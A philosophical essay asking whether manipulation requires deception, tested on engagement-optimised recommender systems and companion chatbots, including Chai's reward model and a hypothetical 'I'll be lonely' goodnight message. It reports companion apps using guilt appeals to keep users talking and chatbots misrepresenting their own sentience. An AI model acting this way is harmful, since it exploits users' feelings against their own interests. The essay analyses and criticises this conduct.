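# Manipulation without deception, and the regulation of AI systems optimised for engagement

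## What manipulation is, and what it means to optimise for engagement

Manipulation is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually find objectionable, such as guilt trips and nagging. Philosophers agree on little beyond that. In particular, they disagree about the role of deception, which means causing someone to hold a false belief, normally on purpose. Some think a manipulator has to deceive the target or at least conceal something. Others think manipulation is possible even when the target sees exactly what the manipulator is doing.

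The disagreement matters in practice because companies now run software that learns what keeps people using it. A recommender system chooses which video or post a user sees next. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product with a lasting character and a continuing relationship with its user. Companies often tune both to hold attention, and some say so publicly. Disclosing this aim is a good defence against the charge of manipulation if manipulation requires concealment, but a much weaker one if it does not.

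### Persuasion, coercion, deception and manipulation

Suppose a host wants a dinner guest to stay past eleven. The host might point out that freezing rain has started and that the roads will be safer in an hour. If this is true and the guest stays because of it, the host has used rational persuasion, because the guest weighed a reason that bears on the choice. Threatening to tell the guest's employer about something the guest let slip over dinner would be coercion. Saying that the last train leaves at half past twelve, when the host knows it leaves at half past eleven, would be deception. Or the host might sigh that everybody always goes home early and that it will be a long night alone with the washing-up. The guest knows the time, the weather and what the host wants, and stays because leaving now feels unkind. Most people would call the sigh manipulative, although it contains no threat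 and perhaps no falsehood.

The line between manipulation and coercion is a matter of degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) takes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King's 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would have been awkward but far from impossible, and Faden, Beauchamp and King count such in-between cases as manipulation. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say coercion begins when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. The threat to the guest's job may be strong enough to meet that test, but the sigh clearly isn't.

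Deception has no place on this scale, because a lie need not exert any pressure. But it overlaps with manipulation, and some philosophers treat it as a kind of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ten tactics that a fictional character, Irving, might try on another, Tonya, once honest reasons have failed. Some work through Tonya's beliefs, such as exaggerating the advantages of his plan or making her doubt her own judgement. Others, such as nagging her or letting her know that he will sulk if she refuses, can work even if all her beliefs are true. Ordinary speakers call both sorts of tactic manipulation, and the second sort gives the idea of manipulation without deception most of its initial appeal.

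Still, much influence is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, and much of it looks innocent. People dress up for job interviews, although a suit worn once is poor evidence of what someone is usually like. Health campaigns show graphic pictures of diseased lungs to smokers who already know the risks. A definition of manipulation therefore needs a further condition, and rival proposals add concealment, trickery, pressure, or indifference to whether the target gets good reasons. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define manipulation, in a way experts often do, as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". They add that researchers dispute what counts as manipulation. The dispute matters here because, under that definition, a guest who sees through the sigh has not been manipulated, so the definition rules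 out open manipulation without argument.

### Which influences are manipulative, and what makes them wrong

Asking whether the host manipulated the guest is different from asking whether the host did anything wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these the identification question and the evaluation question. The answers constrain each other. For example, anyone who defines manipulation as all influence between rational persuasion and coercion, and holds that it is always wrong, must also condemn wearing a suit to a job interview.

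Most philosophers don't define manipulation as wrongful influence, although doing so would merge the question of what manipulation is with the question of whether it is wrong. Allen Wood argues that moral argument should begin from facts about a situation that give grounds for condemning it, and a word that means "wrongful" by definition cannot supply those facts. Manipulation also seems justified in some cases. Suppose that Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and that Irving, now an interrogator, plays on her feelings until she reveals where it is. He has manipulated her, but hardly anyone thinks he should have held back.

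Philosophers disagree about how to judge Irving. On one view, manipulation is a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but can be outweighed, in his case by the lives he saved. On another, there is only a presumption against manipulation, which lapses altogether in some settings. For example, a striker who feints to the left does not wrong the goalkeeper. Marcia Baron thinks that the presumption sometimes lapses and that, where it applies, weightier considerations can still override it. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because small manipulations put nervous people at ease and get groups through awkward moments. His claim is easier to accept because he uses the word "manipulation" more broadly than most.

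Harm cannot fully explain why manipulation is wrong when it is wrong. Suppose Tonya has left an abusive partner in intention but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision to leave. She is better off, but it would have been better still if he had found another way to help. Many philosophers therefore appeal to autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life according to one's own judgment, or to the idea that a manipulator treats a person as a device to operate.

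Keeping the questions separate makes it easier to say that an app might manipulate a lonely user and still do that user good on balance, or that an app might deserve blame for taking up someone's evenings even though it manipulates nobody.

### Optimising for engagement

Optimising a system for engagement means choosing a measure of use, such as minutes, messages or return visits, and then selecting candidate outputs that raise it or training the system to produce them.

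In a recommender system, the candidates are existing items. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, defines engagement as the actions users take on recommended items, such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. It describes recommendation in four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast procedure that needs little computation then selects candidates that might interest the user from the remaining items, which sometimes number in the billions. A ranking stage scores each candidate, and a final stage adjusts the order, for instance so that the same source does not appear five times in a row.

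The score is where the target enters. In the traditional design, machine-learning models predict how likely the user is to take each kind of action, and the system adds up the predictions using fixed weights:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.30. A post with a 5 per cent chance of each scores 0.55 and ranks higher in the feed, even if most of the replies would be angry.

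Several large platforms have disclosed that they optimise for engagement. According to Moehring and colleagues, the two key metrics for TikTok's recommender are retention, meaning whether users come back, and time spent. The code that X published in January 2026 ranks posts by the predicted probability of engagement, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops*. Platforms that rely on advertising have a clear motive, since more time on the platform means more advertisements sold and more data for targeting them.

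High engagement does not show that a user is badly served. Jonathan Stray, a recommender-systems researcher at Berkeley, points out in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years probably get some value from it. Systems can also be optimised for longer-term use rather than the next click. Pinterest now trains its recommender on rewards that stand in for such use, including deeper sessions and interests new to the user, and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that engagement and retention both rose in tests on live users.

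But people can use a platform heavily without getting much value from it. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that surveyed 715 users of X about their personal values and compared the answers with their feeds. The algorithmic feed was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that fitted them. Engagement can miss what Moehring and colleagues call "long-term user value", meaning outcomes that match a person's considered, forward-looking preferences rather than the impulse of the moment.

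A chatbot has no stock of finished items to rank, so it has to write its own candidate replies. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains how Chai Research did this for its companion app. The language model is tiny by current standards, but the account is unusually frank and the procedure is easy to follow.

They began with 50 million partial conversations from the app's users. In the simplest version of the method, they labelled a chatbot's reply as engaging if the user sent at least one more message after it. They then trained a second, smaller model, the reward model, to predict that label from the reply and the conversation leading up to it:

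R(reply) = P(user continues | reply, conversation so far)

For each message from a live user, the chatbot drafted several replies, four in one set of tests, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. Compared with the same chatbot without a reward model, conversations were up to 70 per cent longer, and retention of new users was more than 30 per cent higher. Irvine and colleagues also mention retraining the chatbot itself on the scores through reinforcement learning. The selection then happens during training, and the model tends to produce high-scoring replies at the first attempt.

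They reasoned that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer. That is plausible, but the label counts any user who writes again as a success, whether they write out of delight or to apologise for leaving.

Recommenders and chatbots also differ in what they can show a person. A recommender can serve a gripping video at midnight, but someone else made the video, and every viewer sees the same one. A chatbot writes its message for one user, in reply to what that user has just typed. A companion chatbot does so in the voice of a character the user may have been talking to for months. In *Explaining companion chatbot*, Rijo (2026) writes that a general assistant answers a question and the session closes, while a companion product stores what the user said last week and brings up subjects unprompted. The business measures the depth and length of the relationship. A companion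 chatbot's candidate replies can therefore include sentences about the relationship itself and about the user's wish to end the conversation.

### The "goodnight" example

Suppose a companion app tells new users, plainly and truthfully, that the companion is a computer program, that its makers tuned it to keep people talking, and that they earn more when conversations run longer. A user reads this, understands it and carries on using the app. Near midnight one night, the user types "goodnight", and the app replies, "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely." The user has work in the morning and had meant to go to sleep, but stays for another forty minutes. Has the app manipulated the user?

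Real products send messages very like this one. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye to five popular companion apps and found guilt appeals and similar tactics, such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", in 37 per cent of the replies. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) mentions an older, related technique called confirmshaming, in which a dialogue box words the user's refusal as a disappointment.

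There is a respectable case for answering no. The makers have told the user what they want and why. The user can close the app at any moment without losing anything. Adults are entitled to spend their evenings on things designed to be hard to put down, and few people accuse a novelist of manipulation for ending a chapter on a cliffhanger.

On the other hand, the reply offers no reason to stay up that the user would accept as good. It does what the host's sigh did. If a friend had sent the same words, most people would call them a guilt trip, and they might still be one even if the friend had said beforehand, "I am going to try to make you feel bad about leaving." A motive can be known and still be ulterior, in the sense that the words suggest a wish for company while the aim is a longer conversation.

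One could reasonably suspect that this example still involves deception. The notice is true, but "I'll be lonely" is false if the app cannot be lonely, and the user may half believe it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations tended to continue for longer after messages in which a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show whether users believed the messages, but false beliefs could well help to keep users talking in many actual cases.

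Suppose the user in the example does not believe the app can feel lonely, even while reading the message. The user also recognises the message as a guilt trip and could explain why a system tuned for long conversations would produce one at that moment. The message still affects the user emotionally, much as a film can make people cry over characters they know are invented. Anyone who holds that manipulation has to be hidden must either conclude that the app is not manipulating this user or identify something in the exchange that the user still does not see.

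## The view that manipulation must be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influence that is intentional and hidden. Influence is hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. The case for this view starts from the observation that people who discover they have been manipulated feel played, and realise that they did not know why they were acting as they were. The paper takes this lack of awareness to be what sets manipulation apart from other kinds of influence.

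The words "could not easily" matter because people miss many things that nobody has hidden. A reader in a hurry may overlook the word "advertisement" in large letters above an article, but would have seen it if they had looked.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a longer defence of the view, compares manipulation with coercion. A threat works only if the victim understands it, and victims sometimes refuse anyway, as when some Germans would not give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis even under threat of death. Coercion leaves people with terrible options but they still choose between them, whereas a manipulator interferes with how they choose. This need not make the target irrational, since someone can reason well from what they see while another person controls what they see.

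They support this with two cases. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Your friends, who don't want to feel like heavy drinkers, keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. Now suppose instead that other friends know you worry about your weight. Without telling you, they agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide to stay sober. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated you, even though you made the better decision in that case. So manipulation can't simply mean leading people into worse decisions. They argue that the cases differ because you could see what the friends with the martinis were doing. You could weigh it against other considerations or resist it, as you could with any other temptation.

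If you see your friends' influence clearly and still give in, Susser and colleagues say that your friends coerced you if the temptation was truly irresistible. If you could have resisted it, you acted on a bad reason, but you were still the one who acted. They treat blatant guilt trips in the same way. They even say that a person who struggles against a temptation and loses through weakness of will has made the final choice. This is the hardest part of the argument to accept, because being able to weigh a temptation is different from managing to do so late at night, and the argument only works if the ability alone is enough.

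### Why online systems seem to fit

In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow observed that few people know enough about others' weaknesses to exploit them routinely, because people hide their weaknesses, even from themselves. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* describes how this obstacle has largely disappeared. Companies collect detailed records of what people do, and patterns in those records show when and how a person is easiest to influence. An app can then use these patterns to choose what to display and when to send a notification. Its users have long since stopped paying attention to the app itself and look only at what it shows them.

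Susser and colleagues' clearest example is a leaked Facebook document, which an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, the company could work out when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "worthless" or "insecure", and advertisers could target those moments. Facebook denied offering such targeting. If it had, few of the teenagers would have known why an advertisement appeared when it did. Susser and colleagues say the targeting would be manipulation "beyond any doubt".

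The point about attention is weaker than the point about data, because Susser and colleagues require the concealment to be intended. A phone's familiarity makes it easier to hide things from its owner, but it is not itself intentional concealment.

### From hidden influence to hidden intention

Nobody understands everything that affects their decisions, so the view needs some account of how much a person has to know for an influence not to count as hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts there is a good one. He asks whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes the warnings effective.

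Susser and colleagues think a rough understanding is enough. Most smokers can guess that health officials want them to stop, and that the pictures work partly through fear and disgust. But suppose it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead. Smokers would rightly feel manipulated. The pictures and the disgust they cause are the same in both cases, and only the purpose differs. An influence can therefore be hidden in the relevant sense even when its target can plainly see it.

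Radim Bělohrad, a Czech philosopher, starts from the claim that manipulators hide their intentions, so he can accept that targets often notice the influence itself. Othello, for example, knows that Iago is advising him, but he thinks the advice comes from a friend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who mistakes an influencer's aim may see no need to think about resisting.

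Bělohrad goes further and concludes that manipulation always involves deception. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, who rejects the conclusion, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

1. Every manipulator fails to be open about their true intentions.
2. This lack of openness gives the target a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind, and that makes it deception.
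3. Therefore all manipulation is deception.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. One objection to the first is that people often see through guilt trips, nagging and seduction. Bělohrad grants this, and that the tactic may work anyway, but he thinks the test is whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about the intention. The host who sighs about the washing-up probably could not say, "I am sighing so that you will feel too guilty to leave," without spoiling the effect. If someone can be completely open and the influence still works, Bělohrad classifies it as coercion.

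The second premise also has a problem, because leaving someone ignorant is different from making them believe something false. A buyer who keeps quiet about why they want a house has not deceived the seller. Cohen cites James Mahon's version of this distinction and argues that a manipulator can keep people in the dark without deceiving them. Bělohrad can reply that manipulators also project an intention they don't have. This is certainly true of Iago, but less clearly true of someone who never mentions what they want.

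One could keep the first premise and drop the second, so that manipulation always conceals something but doesn't always deceive. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum hold a position of this kind. They think deception is one way to hide an influence, but that there are others, such as exploiting a bias the target doesn't notice.

The political theorist Gregory Whitfield proposes an even weaker requirement in *On the concept of political manipulation* (2022). He wants a single concept that covers cases as different as lying about an opponent's record, printing marketing material that looks like a utility bill and redrawing an electoral map to isolate the other party's voters. He defines a manipulator as someone who uses methods that "obscure and render deniable" their intentions towards the target (quoted in Noggle, 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*). Sometimes he seems to require only that a denial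 would be plausible. The host would meet that requirement even if the guest were quite sure what the sigh was for, because the host could still say, "I was only talking about the washing-up." But as Noggle points out, Whitfield would need to explain who has to find the denial plausible, and how plausible it has to be.

An older version of the view adds a condition about what the target would otherwise have done. In his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, Robert Goodin proposed asking whether an influence is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the target's "putative will", which Noggle explains as the choice the person would have made if nobody had interfered. A lie that sends a voter to the wrong polling station meets both conditions. Susser and colleagues drop the second. They think a person can be manipulated and still do what they would have done anyway, because the damage is to how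 they decided.

### What concealment explains

One advantage of the view is that it draws a clear line between manipulation and pressure. A boss who openly threatens to sack people for going home on time may be behaving badly, but the staff know about the threat and can get angry, look for another job or organise. People who don't know they are being influenced can't respond in these ways. Treating manipulation as mild coercion misses this difference.

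The view also shows how an influence can escape critical scrutiny, since people can only examine the influences they know about. Susser and colleagues connect this with two conditions that philosophers often set for autonomy. People must be competent to think through their choices, and they must be able, on reflection, to endorse their reasons as their own. Someone who doesn't know that another person has rearranged their options lacks information they need to think the choice through. They also can't endorse or reject a reason if they don't know it influenced them.

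This also explains why well-meant manipulation might be objectionable. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* describes a person who has fought a bad habit all their life and one day finds it gone. They would be glad, but might also be confused and suspicious about what had changed them. A benevolent manipulator leaves people in much the same position, better off but less able to understand themselves. The authors accept that the benefit can outweigh this harm.

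The view handles some innocent influences well, too. Interviewers know why applicants wear suits, so wearing one isn't manipulative.

### The "goodnight" message

Susser and colleagues discuss a real case much like the companion app's "You're leaving already? I'll be lonely." When drivers tried to log off, Uber's app sometimes asked, "Are you sure you want to go offline?" and told them that demand was high or that they were a few dollars short of an arbitrary total. The prompts exploited people's attachment to goals, and drivers may well have felt manipulated. Susser and colleagues conclude that the drivers weren't manipulated, because the prompts were neither hidden nor significantly targeted.

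By the same reasoning, the companion app is not manipulative, because its user has read the makers' notice about their aim and recognises the guilt trip. This holds even if the user read the notice weeks ago and wasn't thinking about it at midnight, as long as it would have come to mind easily. The message is not manipulative on Goodin's test either. It works against the user's putative will, which was to go to sleep, but it does not deceive this user. Bělohrad could object that the message still presents a wish for company in place of the real aim, but the makers have already stated that aim and the user has understood it. He could hardly call the message coercive when the user can close the app without losing anything.

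Someone who holds this view has to point to something the user doesn't know to find manipulation here. One candidate is how the app selected the message. If the app works like Chai's, the user never sees the drafts it rejected, one of which may have been "Sleep well." But smokers don't need to know the psychology of disgust, so it is hard to see why this user would need to know about the drafts. The user already has a rough but accurate idea of why the message appeared.

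Information about the particular user is a better candidate. Susser and colleagues say they would worry about Uber's prompts if the company secretly tied the earnings goals to a driver's bills. Suppose the user once told the companion about feeling guilty for leaving a sick parent alone, and the system has since learned that this user stays longer when the companion sounds lonely. The general notice doesn't mention this, and the user could not easily find it out. The influence now looks hidden, but the definition also requires that somebody intended to hide it. If the system picked up the pattern during training, perhaps nobody at the company knows about it.

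The user in the example is also unusually well informed. Another user might get the same message, take it for a spontaneous expression of feeling and stay up just as late. On the hidden-influence view, the app could be manipulating the second user but not the first. Susser and colleagues partly address this problem by distinguishing manipulation, which has to succeed, from manipulative practices, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company that sends guilt-inducing goodbyes to millions of people, many of whom don't understand why they get them, could be engaged in a manipulative practice even if some users recognise the tactic.

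### Disclosure as a cure

If an influence has to be hidden to be manipulative, then revealing it should end the manipulation. A company could keep sending the same message as long as its users understood what it was doing. Many people would welcome this result, since companies would only have to be honest about their products.

The honesty would have to be detailed, though. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* warns that telling people that someone is manipulating them isn't enough. They also need to know who is doing it, how and why. The paper argues that ordinary privacy notices are unlikely to achieve this, because short notices leave out what people need and thorough ones overwhelm them. It therefore also calls for limits on collecting the data that reveals people's weaknesses, and for more scepticism about personalisation.

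The companion app's notice discloses who is influencing the user and why, but not that the app used guilt on a particular night because guilt had worked on that user before. To disclose that, the company would probably have to label the message itself, with something like "We chose this reply because you tend to stay when your companion sounds sad."

A label like that might get users to stop, and experiments could test whether it does. But on the hidden-influence view, the app has not manipulated a user who reads and understands the label and still stays up for another forty minutes. A regulator who accepted this view would have to count the label as a complete cure for the manipulation, even if nobody went to bed any earlier.

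## The view that manipulation can be done in the open

A user might well read that label and stay up anyway. People often recognise a guilt trip while it is happening and still give in to it. Many philosophers still consider this manipulation, and Cohen defends the view with everyday examples in which the target sees exactly what is going on.

Over a trivial decision about her daughter's own life, a mother reminds her how hard it was to raise her and asks how she can do this to her now. The daughter easily sees through the tactic but admits that it tends to work on her. Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants Samson to talk about something he would rather keep private. Samson knows why she is wearing it, and he usually talks. Dan feels too lazy to do a maths problem, so he tells John that he finds it a bit too hard and that John will surely solve it in no time. John knows his own vanity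 about maths, but he solves the problem. Two parents have agreed to decide between themselves where the family goes on holiday, and only one of them wants to camp. During the discussion, that parent asks the children who wants to go camping. They cheer, and the other parent gives in. Cohen adds the example of advertisements, which sell things even though people usually recognise them as advertisements.

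Some of these examples are better than others. Dan's involves a lie, since the problem isn't too hard for him. The reluctant parent reasons well, because once the children are cheering it is better to go than to disappoint them. For much the same reason, Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, treats the camping trip as manipulation of a situation rather than a person, and sets it aside. The mother and Delilah are the best examples, because the daughter and Samson need not believe anything false, and what happens to them is what people mean when they complain that someone is "pushing their buttons". Cohen thinks such cases are typical of manipulation, so a definition that excludes them would need a strong justification.

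### Why open manipulation is not always coercion

Bělohrad responds that completely open influence that still works is coercion, not manipulation. Cohen tests this claim on seduction. Coercion usually excuses people, so if open seduction were coercion, a husband could answer a charge of adultery by showing that someone had openly seduced him. Cohen thinks this would be a laughable defence in an alimony case. On Bělohrad's view, sex that followed an open seduction would also count as rape, because coerced sex is not consensual.

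In Rudinow's example, Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife appears in a see-through nightie and starts playing with his shirt buttons. He accuses her of trying to keep him at home, and she admits it at once. Cohen imagines such a husband realising that he can have a pleasant evening whenever he pretends to be going out. His wife sees through the pretence but still prefers to carry on. They are knowingly manipulating each other and either could stop, so it makes little sense to say that each is coercing the other.

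Open influence can also be very mild. According to Cohen, drug companies often choose attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know what the visits are for, get only some pleasant attention from them, and are not coerced, yet the companies evidently find the practice profitable.

Cohen also points out that recognising an influence normally gives a person more control over it. If the mother's guilt trip is coercive when her daughter recognises it, it should be at least as coercive when she doesn't. Bělohrad would then have to call hidden guilt trips coercion as well.

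Bělohrad's remaining test is whether a manipulator could state the intention outright. Cohen doubts that this matters. If a mother only says that she could act hurt, but doesn't do it, it is no surprise that her daughter would feel no guilt. Stating the aim also doesn't always prevent the effect, since placebos seem to help some patients who know they are taking them.

These replies work better against Bělohrad than against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. Those three can agree that Delilah coerces nobody, and say that Samson had a bad reason to talk and acted on it. A reply to them has to explain what Delilah does that an ordinary persuader doesn't.

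### Keeping a motive to oneself

Cohen's second argument is that withholding information from people need not deceive them. This argument doesn't depend on cases of open manipulation, but relies on Thomas Carson, who holds that withholding information can be deceptive if there is a clear expectation, a promise or a professional duty to provide it. People don't usually owe each other an account of their intentions, and Cohen thinks a general duty to give one would invade their privacy.

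The main example concerns Nicole, whose neighbour Isaac has felt worthless since a stroke left him with a minor disability. She needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers how proud he used to be of his carpentry. Instead, she knocks on his door and says she really needs a new shelf. Isaac, who is fond of her, immediately offers to take measurements. Nicole has played on his vanity and affection, and she expects him to think she came for help, though her purpose was to help him. But she does need a shelf, and Cohen thinks it is far-fetched to say she deceived Isaac.

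Nicole deliberately causes a false belief, which is what most definitions of deception require. Cohen therefore needs a narrower definition, and *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2017) gives one. Deceivers feed a person's judgement false information, while manipulators interfere with how the judgement works. Suppose a company colours its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to believe, wrongly, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Pills have to be some colour, and the company makes no false statement by choosing blue. Or suppose one shop announces a 3 per cent surcharge for paying by card, and its neighbour describes the same difference as a discount for cash. Customers may well think the second shop is cheaper, although both shops have told them the truth.

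Carson's condition is useful for assessing companion apps, whatever one decides about Nicole. A company that never mentions tuning its chatbot for long conversations deceives people by its silence only if they have good grounds to expect to be told. It is easier to argue that they have such grounds when the product is sold as a caring friend than when it is a video feed with advertisements. But the user in the "goodnight" example has read the makers' notice, so this argument can't settle whether the app manipulates that user.

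### Weakness and pressure

Rudinow's 1978 definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, began as an attempt to influence someone by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then decided that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness that is supposed to leave the target unable to resist, so he reduced the list to deception and playing on a supposed weakness. Jones's wife plays on a supposed weakness, even though she admits everything. Because the weakness need only be supposed, the manipulator can be wrong about it and still be attempting to manipulate.

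Rudinow's definition covers most of the familiar cases, but it joins two kinds of influence with an "or" and doesn't explain why both count as manipulation. Lying to people and exploiting their vanity look like quite different activities.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe cases of pressure that need no deception either, such as the doctor who will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. Joel Feinberg similarly places ways of getting people to act on a scale of force from outright compulsion to simple requests, with manipulation somewhere in between. The idea of manipulation as pressure fits nagging and sulking, which make refusal unpleasant, but it fits flattery less well because flattery makes agreeing pleasant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most of these writers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

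Pressure is not obviously enough to make an act manipulative, though. Suppose a friend tells you, truthfully, that she will be hurt if you miss her wedding. That makes it harder to stay away, but most people would say she has simply told you something you ought to consider. An account of manipulation needs to explain how her case differs from the mother's.

### Falling short of an ideal

Barnhill compares pairs of cases. In one pair, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, whose real objection is the cost, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear until she feels guilty and cancels. In the other version, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father keeps telling her that it was wrong until she feels guilty and returns it. Her father manipulates her only in the first case, because her guilt there is excessive, while her guilt about the embezzlement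 is appropriate. The first case would still be manipulation even if Janice were "lucidly aware" of what her father was doing.

In a similar pair of cases, someone selling a house bakes cookies before a viewing so that buyers will like the smell, and a bakery puts fresh cookies in an open window for the same reason. A nice smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie, so only the house seller is manipulating anyone.

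The underlying idea comes from a 1996 paper by Robert Noggle. On his account, manipulators try to move people away from ideals for belief, desire and emotion, such as that beliefs should be true and relevant and that emotions should fit the situation. Barnhill found this too broad. For example, an adviser might persuade a president to invade a country by explaining that it will help with re-election. The president's motives are now selfish and fall short of the ideals, but the adviser seems to have informed him about his interests, not manipulated him. Barnhill therefore defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in that person's self-interest, or are probably not in their self-interest in the present situation.

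The word "typically" lets the definition cover kind manipulators, such as a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Barnhill also needs a separate clause to exclude lying and simple intimidation, and admits that this may look ad hoc.

It is also unclear whose ideals count. Noggle's 1996 answer was the manipulator's own, and Barnhill's draft gives the same answer. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects with the example of Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. On this view, Egon could lie to people and play on their fears without manipulating them, because he never moves anyone away from what he thinks ideal. Similarly, the makers of an app could make users feel guilty for ending a conversation without manipulating them, if they truly believed that guilt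 was the proper response. A standard that the influencer doesn't set seems better, although people will then disagree about how much guilt is too much.

### Pressure as a way of causing mistakes

Noggle has since proposed a way to unite pressure and trickery. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), he argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, meaning against their own judgement of what is best. He treats this as a mistake, like the false belief or unsuitable emotion that a trick produces. On his account, manipulation is therefore an attempt to get someone to make a mistake, a definition that doesn't need Rudinow's "or". Noggle defended the theory in a 2025 book and returned to it in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

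The account fits the "goodnight" example well. The user stays up while thinking it best to go to sleep, which is a mistake even if nobody has deceived them.

Pressure may not always work through akrasia. Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that not everyone may be convinced that it does, and refers to criticism in Cohen's 2025 book. Pressure often changes which choice is best, so someone who gives in to it may not be acting against their own judgement. The patient who takes the drug to stay on good terms with the doctor may have judged, correctly, that good terms are worth it. A user might likewise decide that it is worth spending forty minutes to avoid feeling guilty all night.

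Noggle could reply that the guilt has distorted the user's judgement, which would be a mistake of the other kind. That may often be true, but a user could weigh the guilt accurately and still prefer to stay. Noggle's account then gives no clear ground for saying that the message manipulated them. Rudinow's account does, because it depends on what the app's makers were playing on, not on how well the user coped.

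### Good reasons used as levers

All the cases so far involve a feeling or a bias, but people can also use arguments in a way that seems manipulative. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones, and is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers".

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, noticed that these two claims conflict. If manipulators care only about what works, they will use good reasons whenever good reasons work best. His example is a presidential candidate called Green, whose only aim is to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win by campaigning on that, so she asks polling experts what voters care about and adopts the popular policies whether or not she agrees with them. She argues for them persuasively and wins. Most of her voters oppose the environmental policies she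 then pursues.

Gorin asks us to suppose that the popular policies were also the right ones. Then Green gave voters good reasons, and those who voted for her because of them did nothing irrational, but Gorin still thinks she manipulated them. In another of his cases, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months and first wins your trust with honest, sensible advice. They have to leave the country before they can tell the lie. If you later found the plan in their journal, you could reasonably say they had been manipulating you all along, even though everything they told you was true.

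These are strong counterexamples to the idea that manipulators always interfere with reasoning. They don't show that manipulation can be open, because Green and the would-be liar both hide their aims. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could therefore accept both examples.

Suppose Green tells the voters everything. She says she cares only about emissions and chose the rest of her platform from opinion polls, and she gives her arguments for it. The voters check the arguments and find them sound. It is hard to see what is manipulative about this. People listen to barristers and salespeople on the same terms every day, and a sound argument is no worse because the speaker is paid to make it.

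Declaring a motive doesn't remove every risk. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* uses the term "rational manipulation" for arguing soundly while holding back evidence that listeners would find relevant. Someone who cares only about the result has a strong incentive to do this, but listeners who know the speaker's motive can at least ask what evidence is missing.

### Four cases

Four versions of the opening dinner example help to compare these accounts. In each, the host wants company and will say whatever keeps the guest there. In two of them, the host mentions the freezing rain, which is real and a good reason to wait. In the other two, the host sighs about a long night alone with the washing-up, which makes the guest feel guiltier than even the host thinks reasonable. In one version of each pair, the motive is hidden because the guest believes that the host is worried about the roads,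 or takes the sigh for an unguarded remark. In the other, the guest knows the motive because the host has already said, "I'll try anything to keep you here tonight." When the sigh works on a guest who knows the motive, the guest stays while still thinking it would be best to leave.

| Is it manipulation? | Rain, motive hidden | Rain, motive known | Sigh, motive hidden | Sigh, motive known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
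| Hidden-influence view | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Rudinow | Only if hiding the motive is deception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pressure account | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Barnhill | No, unless the false belief about the host counts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noggle, mistake account | No, since staying is no mistake | No | Yes | Yes, through akrasia |
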